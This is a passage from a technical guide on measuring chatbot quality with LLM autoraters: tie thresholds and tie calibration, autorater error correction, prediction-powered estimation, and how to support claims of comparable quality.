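WildBench's rule keeps the slight wins that length can't explain. But a longer answer may win because it includes a step that the shorter one left out, and the rule then counts a real improvement as a tie. It also doesn't correct stronger verdicts that length may have inflated.

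### Tie calibration

On the seven-point scale, the team has only a few values of k to consider. Averaged scores can differ by any amount, so the threshold, now written ε, has many possible values. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) proposes tie calibration, a method for choosing ε from human ratings.

In a comparison of automatic metrics for machine translation, human scores tied on 53% of the English–German translation pairs, mostly because neither translation contained an error. Metric-X, one of the best metrics, gave tied scores to only 0.7% of pairs. Its scores for two perfect translations might differ only slightly, but it would get no credit for scoring them as nearly equal.

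Tie calibration looks for the threshold at which the metric's verdicts best match people's:

1. For each pair, note whether people preferred the first output, preferred the second or called a tie.
2. Calculate the difference between the metric's two scores.
3. Take 0 and every difference that occurs in the data as candidates for ε.
4. For each candidate, treat any difference of at most ε as a tie.
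5. Count the pairs that the metric puts in the same order as people do, add the pairs that are ties for both, and divide by the total number of pairs.
6. Keep the ε with the highest result.

Software can do this quickly by sorting the pairs from the smallest difference to the largest and turning them into ties one at a time. Deutsch and colleagues found that a random 10% of the pairs gave almost the same ε.

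Here is an example with five pairs. A positive number favours the new system, and a human score of 0 is a tie.

| Pair | Human score | Autorater's difference |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.1 |
| B | 0 | -0.2 |
| C | +1 | +0.3 |
| D | -1 | +0.5 |
| E | +3 | +1.1 |

| ε | Autorater's ties | Correct verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | C, E | 40% |
| 0.1 | A | A, C, E | 60% |
| 0.2 | A, B | A, B, C, E | 80% |
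| 0.3 | A, B, C | A, B, E | 60% |
| 0.5 | A, B, C, D | A, B, E | 60% |
| 1.1 | all | A, B | 40% |

The best threshold is 0.2. A smaller one misses ties that people saw, and a larger one turns the autorater's correct verdict on pair C into a tie. The autorater is wrong on pair D at every threshold, because it prefers the wrong answer and a tie would also count as wrong.

An accuracy measure that ignored ties would reward the autorater for calling more pairs ties. At ε = 0.5, the autorater picks a winner only for E, and it is right, so its accuracy would be 100%. Deutsch and colleagues warn against combining tie calibration with such a measure.

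They also showed that some older measures can be gamed without any calibration. When they rounded Metric-X's scores into a few broad groups, its average correlation with human scores rose sharply. For some sentences, every translation now had the same score, which left the correlation undefined. Such sentences were usually dropped from the average, so the rounding removed many of the hardest cases from the test.

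### Objections to tie calibration

The best ε depends on how often people call ties. Deutsch and colleagues chose a threshold for one metric, BLEURT-20, on one year's data and applied it to another year's. For English–German translation, this changed accuracy by only about 2% in relative terms. For Chinese–English, where human ties had risen from 23% to 41% of pairs, the threshold worked poorly on the other year's data. The chatbot team could have the same problem if it calibrated on simple questions, where both answers are usually fine, and then tested on difficult ones.

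A high human tie rate also lets a useless metric score close to real ones. Deutsch and colleagues included a metric that called every English–German pair a tie, and its accuracy was 53.4%. The best real metric reached 60.5% after calibration, and one based on GPT-3.5 reached only 54.5%. A team should therefore report the accuracy of always answering "tie" beside its autorater's accuracy.

Another objection is that Deutsch and colleagues chose ε on the same data they used to rank the metrics. They argue that the comparison is fair because every metric gets the same treatment. That's reasonable for ranking metrics, but the chatbot team wants to know how well one autorater will do on new pairs. If it picks the ε that gives the highest accuracy and reports the accuracy on the same pairs, the result will be too high. It should choose ε on one set of human-rated pairs and measure accuracy on another.

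Using a single threshold also assumes that a difference means the same thing everywhere on the scale. A gap of 0.2 between two excellent answers may well be noise, while the same gap between two poor ones could separate a partly useful answer from a useless one. In practice, tie calibration mostly created ties between translations with high scores. Deutsch and colleagues suggest first finding the score above which a translation counts as perfect, then calibrating on the remaining pairs.

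When a threshold defines ties, two answers can each tie with a third without tying with each other. If three answers score 1, 2 and 3 and the threshold is 1, the second ties with both of the others, but the third beats the first. This isn't a problem when there are only two systems, but it can be when a team ranks several answers to one prompt.

*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) cites research that found tie calibration unreliable, and avoids the issue by comparing only whole systems, whose average scores rarely tie. Deutsch himself helped to develop an alternative, presented in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025). The paper objects that accuracy penalizes an autorater as much for misranking two outputs that humans scored almost equally as for misranking two they scored far apart.

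Their measure, Pairwise Difference Pearson, needs no threshold. It takes the difference between two outputs' human scores (h) and the difference between their metric scores (a), for every pair of outputs from the same prompt. It then correlates the two sets of differences over all prompts at once. Each pair enters in both directions, so the averages are zero and the formula simplifies to:

correlation = sum of (h × a) / √(sum of h² × sum of a²)

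On the five pairs, the correlation is 3.1 / √(11 × 1.6) = 0.74. If people had scored pair D at -3 instead of -1, the autorater's mistake would be much more serious. Accuracy at the best threshold would still be 80%, but the correlation would drop to 0.38.

DiIanni and Deutsch tested both measures with a decoy metric that used only the translation. Without the original text, it could score how well a translation read but not whether it was accurate. The decoy ranked 6th of 26 metrics under tie-calibrated accuracy and 16th under the new measure. In another test, they treated two further rounds of human ratings as metrics. For English–German, these ranked 1st and 2nd under the new measure, and 5th and 8th under tie-calibrated accuracy.

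This is good evidence that accuracy gives too much weight to small differences, at least in translation. But one extreme score can distort the new measure. The measure also treats the steps on a scale as equal, which the labels on the seven-point scale don't justify. And it measures only how good the autorater is, so a team that wants to report wins, ties and losses still has to choose a threshold.

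### How much a slight preference is worth

Meta's rule makes sense if slight preferences are mostly noise. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives some evidence that slight preferences are less reliable than strong ones. People compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. They used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

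| First choice | Preferred the same answer again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |

The 58.6% is further from guessing than it looks, because a person who changed their mind could also switch to "about the same". The difference between the two rows is plausible but uncertain. The 75 judgements came from only ten people, and even if they were all independent, with so few cases a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six.

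The researchers responded by leaving out slight preferences when they trained and tested their model of what users prefer. This reduced the number of pairs with a preferred answer from 673 to 291. A model trained on clear preferences may learn more from each example, but its accuracy on clear preferences doesn't measure how well it predicts slight ones, which made up more than half of the 673 pairs.

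Counting every slight preference as a tie can discard useful evidence, because preferences that are individually unreliable can be informative in aggregate. Suppose one system is slightly better on 400 questions, and a rater picks its answer only 60% of the time. The expected result is 240 to 160, which is four standard deviations from the 200 to 200 expected if the rater were choosing at random.

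The loss is greatest when a change brings many small improvements. Suppose a new system is slightly better on 120 questions, slightly worse on 40 and about the same on 40. At k = 0 its half-win rate is 70%. At k = 1 all 200 pairs are ties, so the rate is exactly 50% and the usual formula gives a confidence interval of zero width, which would look like proof that the systems are identical.

Small losses can also go undetected. If each of five successive releases is slightly worse than the one before, all five could pass a test at k = 1 and leave users with a chatbot clearly worse than the original. An occasional comparison with a fixed older version would reveal the cumulative decline.

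Kim found a similar drawback when a threshold determined which revisions to accept. A new version of a table replaced the old one only if it scored higher by a set margin. On the financial tables, the margins that prevented a drop in quality did so because no revision met them.

In the chatbot team's data, the new system has 70 slight wins and the baseline has 20. Random noise can't explain that gap, since it would give each system about 45, give or take 9. Either the new system is slightly better on many questions, or the autorater has a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers. The team can't tell which from the scores or by changing k, so it needs human ratings of those 90 pairs.

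### Instructions that create ties

The wording of the autorater's instructions also affects the number of ties. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* tested whether telling autoraters to ignore decoration, such as citations or other signs of a source, also makes them ignore real differences in quality. It used TraceJudgeBench, a set of paired answers in which one answer in each pair has such decoration.

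The most useful pairs for this purpose fall into three groups:

- **Equivalent pairs.** Both answers have the same content, but one has citations added. The right verdict is a tie. There are 200 such pairs from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article, and 200 from FinQA, a set of financial calculations.
- **Soft pairs.** Both answers are correct and use the same main evidence, but the plain one is a little more specific. Two people judged all 100 pairs, and both preferred the plain answer in only one.
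- **Moderate pairs.** Both answers are correct, but the one with citations leaves out a necessary step in the evidence. Both people preferred the plain answer in 91 of the 100 pairs.

For example, one moderate pair consists of a plain and a cited answer to a question about where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. Both correctly name Coahuila in Mexico, but only the plain answer includes the fact that connects the Black Seminoles to the people living there.

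When simply asked to pick the better answer from equivalent HotpotQA pairs, the autoraters often chose the version with citations. GPT-5.5 did so 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9%, and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. The strictest instruction changed all these verdicts to ties, the correct result for equivalent answers.

The researchers tried five levels of instruction. This table shows how often the autorater chose the better answer on the moderate HotpotQA pairs. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties.

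| Instruction | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Pick the better answer, or a tie | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 1: Don't favour an answer just for looking sourced | 100% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 99.5% |
| 2: Ignore citations, length and polish unless they add something necessary | 99% | 91% | 82.5% | 97% |
| 3: Judge correctness first, then completeness of support | 99% | 71.5% | 79% | 43% |
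| 4: Call a tie if both final answers are correct | 2% | 11% | 15% | 52% |

The collapse at level 4 is not very surprising, because the instruction there is to call a tie when correct answers differ only in their supporting detail, which is how the moderate pairs differ. GPT-5.5 probably returned 98% ties because it followed the instruction, not because it couldn't detect the difference.

Level 3 is more worrying, because it tells the autorater to separate equally correct answers by how completely they are supported. Claude still called 28.5% of the comparisons ties, and Gemma 57%. Claude called 42 of the 100 pairs a tie in at least one order, but people had called only 5 of those 42 pairs a tie. On a separate set of 50 financial pairs, where one answer skipped a step in the calculation, DeepSeek chose the better answer only 46% of the time at level 3.

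From these results, the researchers interpret a tie differently for each of three kinds of pair, which an overall tie rate combines. On equivalent pairs, a tie is correct. On soft pairs, where people mostly chose ties themselves, it may be a fair expression of uncertainty. On moderate pairs, it means that the autorater has failed to report a difference that people can see.

A stricter instruction doesn't always require a trade-off, though. At level 2, GPT-5.5 called ties on 99.5% of the soft pairs and still chose the better answer in 99% of the moderate ones. DeepSeek did best at level 1, scoring 97.5% and 96.5% respectively on the same measures. A team could make similar sets of equivalent and clearly different pairs from its own chatbot's answers, then choose the mildest instruction that works well on both.

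Another remedy, TRACE, split the judgement into two calls. The first call removed the citations and listed each answer's claims, supporting facts and missing steps. The second call compared the two lists. TRACE chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of the moderate comparisons, but it cost more than five times as much as a single call. Part of its success may come from the first call, since identifying an answer's missing steps already involves some judging.

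The pairs followed fixed templates, and only two people judged most of the samples, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But changing the wording of an instruction can move the tie threshold even when k stays the same. If the chatbot team edits its autorater's prompt between releases, it can't assume that a change in the tie rate came from a change in the chatbot.

### Choosing k and reporting the result

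The team should choose k before it sees the scores, based on what the labels mean and what it wants to know. On its scale, "about the same" means that no difference would matter to the user, so a score of +1 means a difference might matter. This favours k = 0. If the team only wants to know about differences that most users would notice, k = 1 fits better, because those differences begin at "better". The team should record its choice and the reason.

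If the team averages several ratings of each pair, it also has to say how k applies to fractional averages. At k = 0, one "slightly better" and five "about the same" ratings average 0.17, which counts as a win. At k = 0.5, a win would require an average closer to "slightly better" than to "about the same".

The next step is to check the choice against human ties, preferably on pairs from an earlier release. With whole-number scores this is simple, because moving from k = 0 to k = 1 affects only the pairs that the autorater scored -1 or +1. Each of those pairs that people called a tie becomes correct, and each one on which people agreed with the autorater's choice becomes wrong. Suppose people's verdicts on the 90 slight preferences were:

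| Autorater's score | People prefer new system | People call a tie | People prefer baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (70 pairs) | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| -1 (20 pairs) | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The autorater is right on 30 + 10 = 40 of these pairs at k = 0 and on 30 + 7 = 37 at k = 1, so tie calibration would give k = 0.

But k = 0 gives a less accurate win rate than k = 1, even though more of its verdicts are correct. People preferred the new system in 33 of the 90 pairs and the baseline in 20, a lead of 13, compared with 50 according to the autorater. If people agree with the autorater on the other 110 pairs, where the new system trails by 20, the new system's half-win rate according to people is 48.3%. The autorater's rate is 57.5% at k = 0, about 9 points too high, and 45% at k = 1, about 3 points too low.

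The team should look at both the verdicts and the win rate before choosing k. In this example, neither threshold gives the right answer, because the autorater's slight preferences contain some real information but also a bias towards the new system, and a threshold can't correct this kind of bias. Counting the slight preferences in full exaggerates the new system's lead, and discarding them hides the small lead it really has.

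The team should publish the wins, ties and losses at every k, or the number of pairs at each score. It should label the result at its chosen k as the main one and say if another k changes which system is ahead. It also needs to keep k, which limits how far apart two answers may be and still tie, separate from the equivalence margin, which limits how far the overall win rate may differ from parity.

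For the 200 pairs, the release notes could read, "The new system's answers were better more often than they were worse (100 wins, 30 ties, 70 losses). When we count only differences that most users would notice, they were worse more often (30 wins, 120 ties, 50 losses)." A team that had planned to write "of comparable quality" would then have to look at the 50 losses first, especially the 24 in which the new system's answer was much worse.

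## Correcting a win rate for the autorater's errors

A sample of human ratings shows how often the autorater gets a pair wrong and in which direction, so it can correct for an autorater that leans towards one system, which no tie threshold can do. The chatbot team already has human ratings of its 200 pairs, so it can report people's win rate for those. It needs a correction if it runs the autorater on another 1,000 questions and can afford to have people rate only some of them.

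### Random and one-sided errors

Suppose there are no ties, people prefer the new system in 58% of pairs, and the autorater reverses a random 20% of the verdicts. The new system keeps 80% of its wins and gains 20% of the baseline's:

0.58 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.2 = 54.8%

Its lead over parity has shrunk from 8 points to 4.8. If the autorater reverses a share e of the verdicts at random, then:

observed rate = 50% + (1 − 2e) × (true rate − 50%)

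On average, random errors don't put the wrong system ahead unless the autorater is wrong more than half the time, but they do make a lead harder to detect. With 20% of verdicts reversed, the team needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons to distinguish the same true lead from an even split.

One-sided errors are worse because they can make the losing system appear to win. Suppose people prefer the new system in 48% of pairs. The autorater agrees with them on all of those pairs but reverses 20% of the baseline's wins, perhaps because it overrates longer answers or answers from its own model family. The new system's observed win rate is then 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.2 = 58.4%.

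| Comparisons | 95% interval around 58.4% |
|---|---|
| 200 | 51.6% to 65.2% |
| 2,000 | 56.2% to 60.6% |
| 20,000 | 57.7% to 59.1% |

The true rate of 48% is outside all three intervals, and more comparisons only make the wrong answer more precise.

### Correcting for two outcomes

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts a 1978 formula that uses the results of an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a condition is. The formula needs the autorater's sensitivity and specificity, measured on pairs that people have also rated. Sensitivity is how often the autorater picks the new system when people prefer the new system, and specificity is how often it picks the baseline when people prefer the baseline.

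The autorater's wins for the new system include the real wins it recognised and the losses it got wrong:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

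If the observed rate is 55% and both sensitivity and specificity are 0.8, the true rate is (0.55 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.6 = 58.3%. The formula also works when the errors are one-sided. In the example above, sensitivity is 1 and specificity is 0.8, so the estimate is (0.584 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.8 = 48%.

Lee and colleagues' main simulation uses a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9. With those error rates, one of two evenly matched systems would appear to win 60% of comparisons. The observed win rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above.

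The corrected rate is less certain than the observed one, because the team has only estimated the autorater's error rates. For n autorater verdicts, and human-rated pairs of which people gave a to the new system and b to the baseline, the variance is:

[observed × (1 − observed) / n + (1 − true)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / b + true² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / a] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

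Suppose the 55% comes from 1,000 verdicts, and people rated a separate random sample of 200 pairs, preferring the new system in 117 and the baseline in 83. The corrected win rate then has a standard error of 5.4 points, so its 95% interval runs from about 48% to 69%. An ordinary interval around the 55%, which ignores the autorater's errors, would run from 52% to 58%. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, ordinary intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the errors canceled. The corrected intervals, which include a small adjustment for limited data, contained it about 95% of the time.

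The correction doesn't always improve a ranking. Lee and colleagues ranked six older models by win rate on Chatbot Arena data, using part of the human votes to estimate each judge's error rates. They repeated this with 100 random splits of the data and counted how often the whole ranking matched the one from human votes.

| Judge | Human votes used for correction | Correct ranking, raw | Correct ranking, corrected |
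|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw ranking was already mostly right, so a correction based on few human votes added more noise than it removed bias.

### When human ratings alone are more precise

A team with 200 human ratings could ignore the autorater and report the win rate from those ratings alone. In the example above, that rate would have a standard error of 3.5 points, compared with 5.4 for the corrected rate. Even with unlimited autorater verdicts, the corrected rate's standard error would only fall to 4.7.

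Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise, assuming unlimited autorater verdicts. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.854. Even then, the correction is more precise only when the true rate is within a range around 50%, which is about 17% to 83% when both are 0.9.

None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences, when estimating GPT-4's win rate. Whether a judge meets the condition therefore depends on the comparison as well as the judge, and a team comparing two similar systems should expect its judge not to meet it.

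The correction does badly here because it uses the 200 human ratings only to estimate the autorater's error rates, even though a random sample of human ratings also measures the win rate directly.

### Wins, ties and losses

With ties, the team needs a three-by-three table of errors instead of two numbers. The table below comes from the 100 invented comparisons used earlier to calculate agreement. Each row shows how often the autorater gives each verdict when people give a particular one.

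| People's verdict | Autorater: loss | Autorater: tie | Autorater: win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 75% | 5% | 20% |
| Tie | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Win | 15% | 5% | 80% |

Each observed share is a mixture of the true shares. For ties:

observed ties = 0.05 × true losses + 0.20 × true ties + 0.05 × true wins

Wins and losses have similar equations, and solving all three together gives the true shares. In matrix notation, the team arranges the error table with people's verdicts as columns, then multiplies the observed shares by the table's inverse. If the autorater reports 40.5% losses, 9.5% ties and 50% wins on a new set of pairs, the solution is 30% losses, 30% ties and 40% wins.

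The corrected tie rate is very unstable because this autorater rarely calls a tie, even when people do. If it had reported 10.5% ties instead of 9.5%, with the gap between wins and losses unchanged, the corrected tie rate would have risen from 30% to 36.7%. An observed tie rate below 5% would imply a negative number of true ties. The half-win rate is much steadier: it is 55% after correction, and the extra percentage point of observed ties would raise it by only 0.3 points.

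A seven-point scale would be even harder to correct because its error table has 42 separate rates, compared with six for three outcomes. Lee and colleagues simulated a six-point scale with a judge that avoided extreme scores, using 1,000 items and 200 human ratings. The correction removed most of the bias. For "weak accept", the true count was 250, the judge's count averaged 312 and the corrected count averaged 265. But the corrected count was about five times as variable as the judge's count. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories or assuming that some errors, such as those between distant scores, don't happen.

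### Prediction-powered estimation

Prediction-powered estimation avoids the error table. It starts with people's average and uses the autorater to adjust it:

estimate = human mean + λ × (autorater mean on unlabelled items − autorater mean on labelled items)

Labelled items are those that people also rated. The term in brackets shows whether the unlabelled items look better or worse for the new system than the labelled ones, and λ sets the weight of that difference. The formula uses only averages, so it works directly on the half-win scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.

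Suppose the autorater alone rates 1,000 pairs and gives them a mean score of 56%. On another 150 pairs, which both people and the autorater rate, the mean score is 50% from people and 57% from the autorater. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.46 for people, 0.48 for the autorater and 0.45 for the difference between their scores on the same pair.

With λ = 1, the estimate is 50% + (56% − 57%) = 49%. This equals the autorater's 56% minus the 7 points by which it overstated the win rate on the labelled pairs. The standard error is √(0.48² / 1,000 + 0.45² / 150), or 4.0 points. Using people's ratings alone gives a standard error of 0.46 / √150, or 3.8 points, so adding the autorater this way makes the estimate less precise.

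A smaller λ does better. The best value is:

λ = covariance / (autorater variance × (1 + labelled items / unlabelled items))

The covariance measures how much the two sets of scores move together. Here it is (0.46² + 0.48² − 0.45²) / 2 = 0.120, so λ = 0.120 / (0.48² × 1.15), or about 0.45.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Autorater alone | 56.0% | 1.5 points |
| People alone (λ = 0) | 50.0% | 3.8 points |
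| Combined, λ = 1 | 49.0% | 4.0 points |
| Combined, λ = 0.45 | 49.5% | 3.2 points |

People alone would need about 200 ratings to reach a standard error of 3.2 points, so the autorater is worth about 50 extra human ratings. Unlimited autorater verdicts would be worth only about 11 more. The autorater's own standard error is by far the smallest in the table, but it does not include the 7-point bias.

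*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for two outcomes and large random samples, prediction-powered estimation has a lower variance than the sensitivity and specificity correction, even with λ = 1. In the example with 1,000 verdicts and 200 human ratings, prediction-powered estimation with the best λ has a standard error of 2.9 points, compared with 5.4 for the correction and 3.5 for the human ratings alone.

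*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) shows that, with plenty of autorater verdicts, the share of human ratings a team saves equals the square of the correlation between the autorater's scores and people's. In the invented case, the correlation is 0.54, so the team can save at most 29%. In the paper's tests on Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4 as the autorater saved an average of 12.2%. A small model trained on human votes about other systems saved 24.8%, up from 8.3% before training. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 saved 11.9% and the trained model saved 12.6%.

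These savings are modest, and a current autorater may produce larger ones. A team can estimate its own saving from a few dozen human ratings before adopting the method. Estimating λ from the same ratings adds a little bias, but Zhou and colleagues found it negligible.

Divekar and Majumder (2026), in *PRECISE*, used the method at Amazon to test whether rewriting customers' queries improved shopping searches in India. With 100 human-labelled queries and about 8,400 unlabelled ones, it identified the best of three versions, and a live experiment confirmed the choice. They also tested the method on a public data set with only 30 labelled queries, where the human labels alone gave a standard error of 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements of 300 unlabelled queries reduced the error to 3.45, but using 60,000 gave no improvement. The weaker Claude 3 Haiku raised it to 4.80. Extra unlabelled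 data shouldn't make the estimate worse if λ is right, so 30 labels may have been too few to tune the method reliably.

### Larger systems that combine people and autoraters

A team that compares many models can also share information between them. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2026) combines ratings from up to 24 weak autoraters with a small set of human ratings. Its method describes each model, prompt and rater with ten numbers. These roughly represent a model's skills, the skills a prompt requires and the skills a rater rewards. The method estimates the numbers for models and prompts from the autoraters' ratings, then uses the human ratings only to estimate what people reward.

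On three tests of text and image generation, the method predicted unseen human ratings better than methods that used human ratings alone. With 10% of the human ratings, which was still about 1,800 comparisons in the image test, it could also detect differences between models within narrow categories. For example, the image model Imagen was significantly worse than SDXL on one category of prompts, while the data showed no clear difference on another. In simulations, the method coped with autoraters that shared a bias as long as they were varied. It did worse when they were near-copies of one another and disagreed with people.

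Estimating a separate value for every combination of autorater verdicts can also waste human ratings. Seven autoraters that each choose between a win, a tie and a loss can produce 2,187 combinations, and most would never appear among a few hundred labelled pairs. In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) compared simple ways of combining seven judges, such as a weighted average, with a table containing an entry for every combination. The simple methods had a lower error in 16 of 20 tests, and the difference was clear in 11.

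Another approach is to train the autorater to predict how people's opinions divide. Suppose that, for every pair of answers, 60% of people would prefer the new system's. An autorater that always picks the majority's choice gives the new system a win rate of 100%, even though no other way of picking one answer per pair would agree with people more often. If the autorater instead predicts a 60% probability for each pair, averaging those probabilities gives the correct win rate of 60%.

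In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two small models to make such predictions. For Gemma-2-9B, training reduced the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities to 0.076, compared with 0.107 for the best prompting method. The share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped rose from 81% to 89%. For the same total number of labels, labelling 50,000 pairs once each worked better than labelling 5,000 pairs ten times each.

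All of those labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen characters, so these results show agreement with simulated people. On a separate test with three human experts per pair, the trained Gemma model matched the majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. Despite this improvement, the team would still need human ratings to check the resulting win rate.

Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, uses a model trained on millions of human votes to score new systems before people have voted on them. Its AutoEval scores (2026) work as follows:

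1. Sample real prompts and answers from the live site.
2. Have the new system answer the same prompts.
3. Score both answers with the trained model and turn the difference into a probability that people would prefer the new system's answer.
4. Combine these predicted votes with real human votes on other systems to place the new one in the ranking.

Arena trained the scoring model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on systems released later. The rank correlation between AutoEval scores and live scores was above 0.98. Across more than 40 systems, AutoEval picked the better system in over 90% of pairs whose live scores differed by more than 10 points, and in every pair whose scores differed by more than 15. If these are ordinary Elo points, a 10-point gap corresponds to a win rate of only about 51.4%, so this is a demanding test.

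AutoEval's first score for a new system uses no human votes on that system. If the scoring model overrates the system's style, nothing corrects the error until people vote, which is why Arena labels these scores and updates them later. Arena also reports that users' preferences change over time, and that the scoring model has to treat ties explicitly instead of counting every vote as a win or a loss.

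A team can also have the autorater abstain when its confidence is low. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses human-labelled pairs to set a confidence threshold that limits the error rate among accepted verdicts. With a limit of 10%, the actual error rate was 9.7% to 9.9%. The method excludes ties, and the accepted pairs are probably the easier ones, so their win rate may not represent the whole set. The remaining errors could also all favour one system. The method is more useful for choosing which pairs to send to people than for correcting a win rate.

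### When a correction fails

All these corrections assume that something about the labelled pairs also holds for the unlabelled ones. The assumption is safest when people rate pairs picked at random from the current comparison. It is riskier when the team reuses ratings from an earlier release, another pair of systems or a different mix of prompts.

Suppose the autorater has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and the team reuses old ratings in which people preferred the new system 75% of the time. The autorater's errors cancel on those pairs, so it also gives 75% and appears unbiased. On the current pairs the true rate is 50%, but the autorater gives 60%. Prediction-powered estimation with λ = 1 also gives 60%, and a smaller λ would pull the estimate towards 75%. The sensitivity and specificity correction correctly gives 50%, because only the mix of wins and losses has changed.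 Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, despite its higher variance.

That advantage disappears if the autorater's error rates change too. In the earlier example, the correction turned an observed 55% into 58.3% by assuming that sensitivity and specificity were both 0.8. If specificity on the current pairs is 0.7 instead, the true rate is 50%, and the correction has increased the error from 5 points to about 8.

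Error rates can differ greatly between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark answers to exam questions as right or wrong, and measured sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. These are the results for answers by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Subject | Judge | Gemma 3's answers | Qwen 2.5's answers |
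|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, applying the same error rates to both models could rank the worse model ahead, with an interval that appeared to rule out the right answer. The formula divides by the quantity in the table, so a weak judge magnifies any mismatch between the models' error rates. In one of Fiedler's simulations, the corrected scores were further from the truth than the raw ones.

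Fiedler recommends measuring the error rates separately for each model before sharing them across models. This removes much of the savings from reusing old human ratings, because the team needs new ones to check whether the old ones still apply. If the error rates turn out to be stable for a particular judge and set of models, later comparisons can share them.

A different mix of prompts is sometimes easier to correct for. If the old sample had too few refund questions, the team can give its refund pairs more weight. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), this kind of reweighting requires that people's verdicts on a given kind of item haven't changed and that the labelled sample covers every kind of item in the new set.

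The chatbot team should therefore pick about 150 of its next 1,000 questions at random, have people rate both systems' answers to them, and use prediction-powered estimation with a tuned λ. It should report the human, autorater and combined win rates, each with its standard error. If it changes the autorater's model or prompt, it can keep the human ratings but must rerun the autorater on all the pairs.

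## Deciding whether two systems are of comparable quality

The chatbot team now has a half-win rate, an interval around it and an estimate of the autorater's errors. It still has to decide whether they support the sentence in its release notes, that the new system is "of comparable quality". Developers use that phrase for at least four different claims:

- Most comparisons are ties.
- The new system wins or ties more than half of its comparisons.
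- Its half-win rate doesn't differ significantly from 50%.
- Its half-win rate is within a margin of 50% that the team fixed in advance.

Only the claim with a margin limits how much worse the new system could be.

### How a worse system can look comparable

Suppose people would prefer the old system's answer in 80% of pairs and the new system's in 20%, but the autorater labels a random 80% of pairs as ties. On 25 pairs, the expected result for the new system is 1 win, 20 ties and 4 losses. Most comparisons are ties, and the new system wins or ties 84% of them. Its half-win rate is 44%, with a 95% interval from 36% to 52%, so it doesn't differ significantly from 50%. A developer could use any of these results to call the systems comparable, even though people prefer the old one four times as often.

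A wide tie threshold has a similar effect. At k = 2, the new system wins or ties 88% of comparisons, although it loses more than twice as many as it wins.

Collecting less data makes a significant difference harder to detect. With 200 rated pairs, the new system is significantly ahead at k = 0. If the team had rated only 40 pairs, with the same proportions of wins, ties and losses, the 95% interval would run from 43% to 72% and the lead would no longer be significant.

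*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports an inconclusive comparison of two automated judges. Over 75 dialogue turns, one judge won 17 times and the other 25 times, with 33 ties, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.28). The trailing judge's half-win rate is 44.7%, with a 90% interval from about 38% to 52%, so the two judges could be equally good, or the trailing judge could be about 12 points below parity.

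### Non-inferiority and equivalence

An ordinary significance test assumes that two systems are equal and measures the evidence against that assumption. When the data are too weak to reject it, a team may mistakenly treat it as confirmed. An equivalence test instead assumes that the difference is at least as large as the margin, and the data have to rule this out, so a team with too little data fails to establish equivalence.

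Brom and Li (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, distinguish four possible results of a comparison. For a half-win rate and a margin of 10 points, they are:

| Result | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Superior | 95% interval entirely above 50% |
| Non-inferior | 95% interval entirely above 40% |
| Equivalent | 90% interval entirely between 40% and 60% |
| No difference detected | 95% interval includes 50%, and the result meets none of the requirements above |

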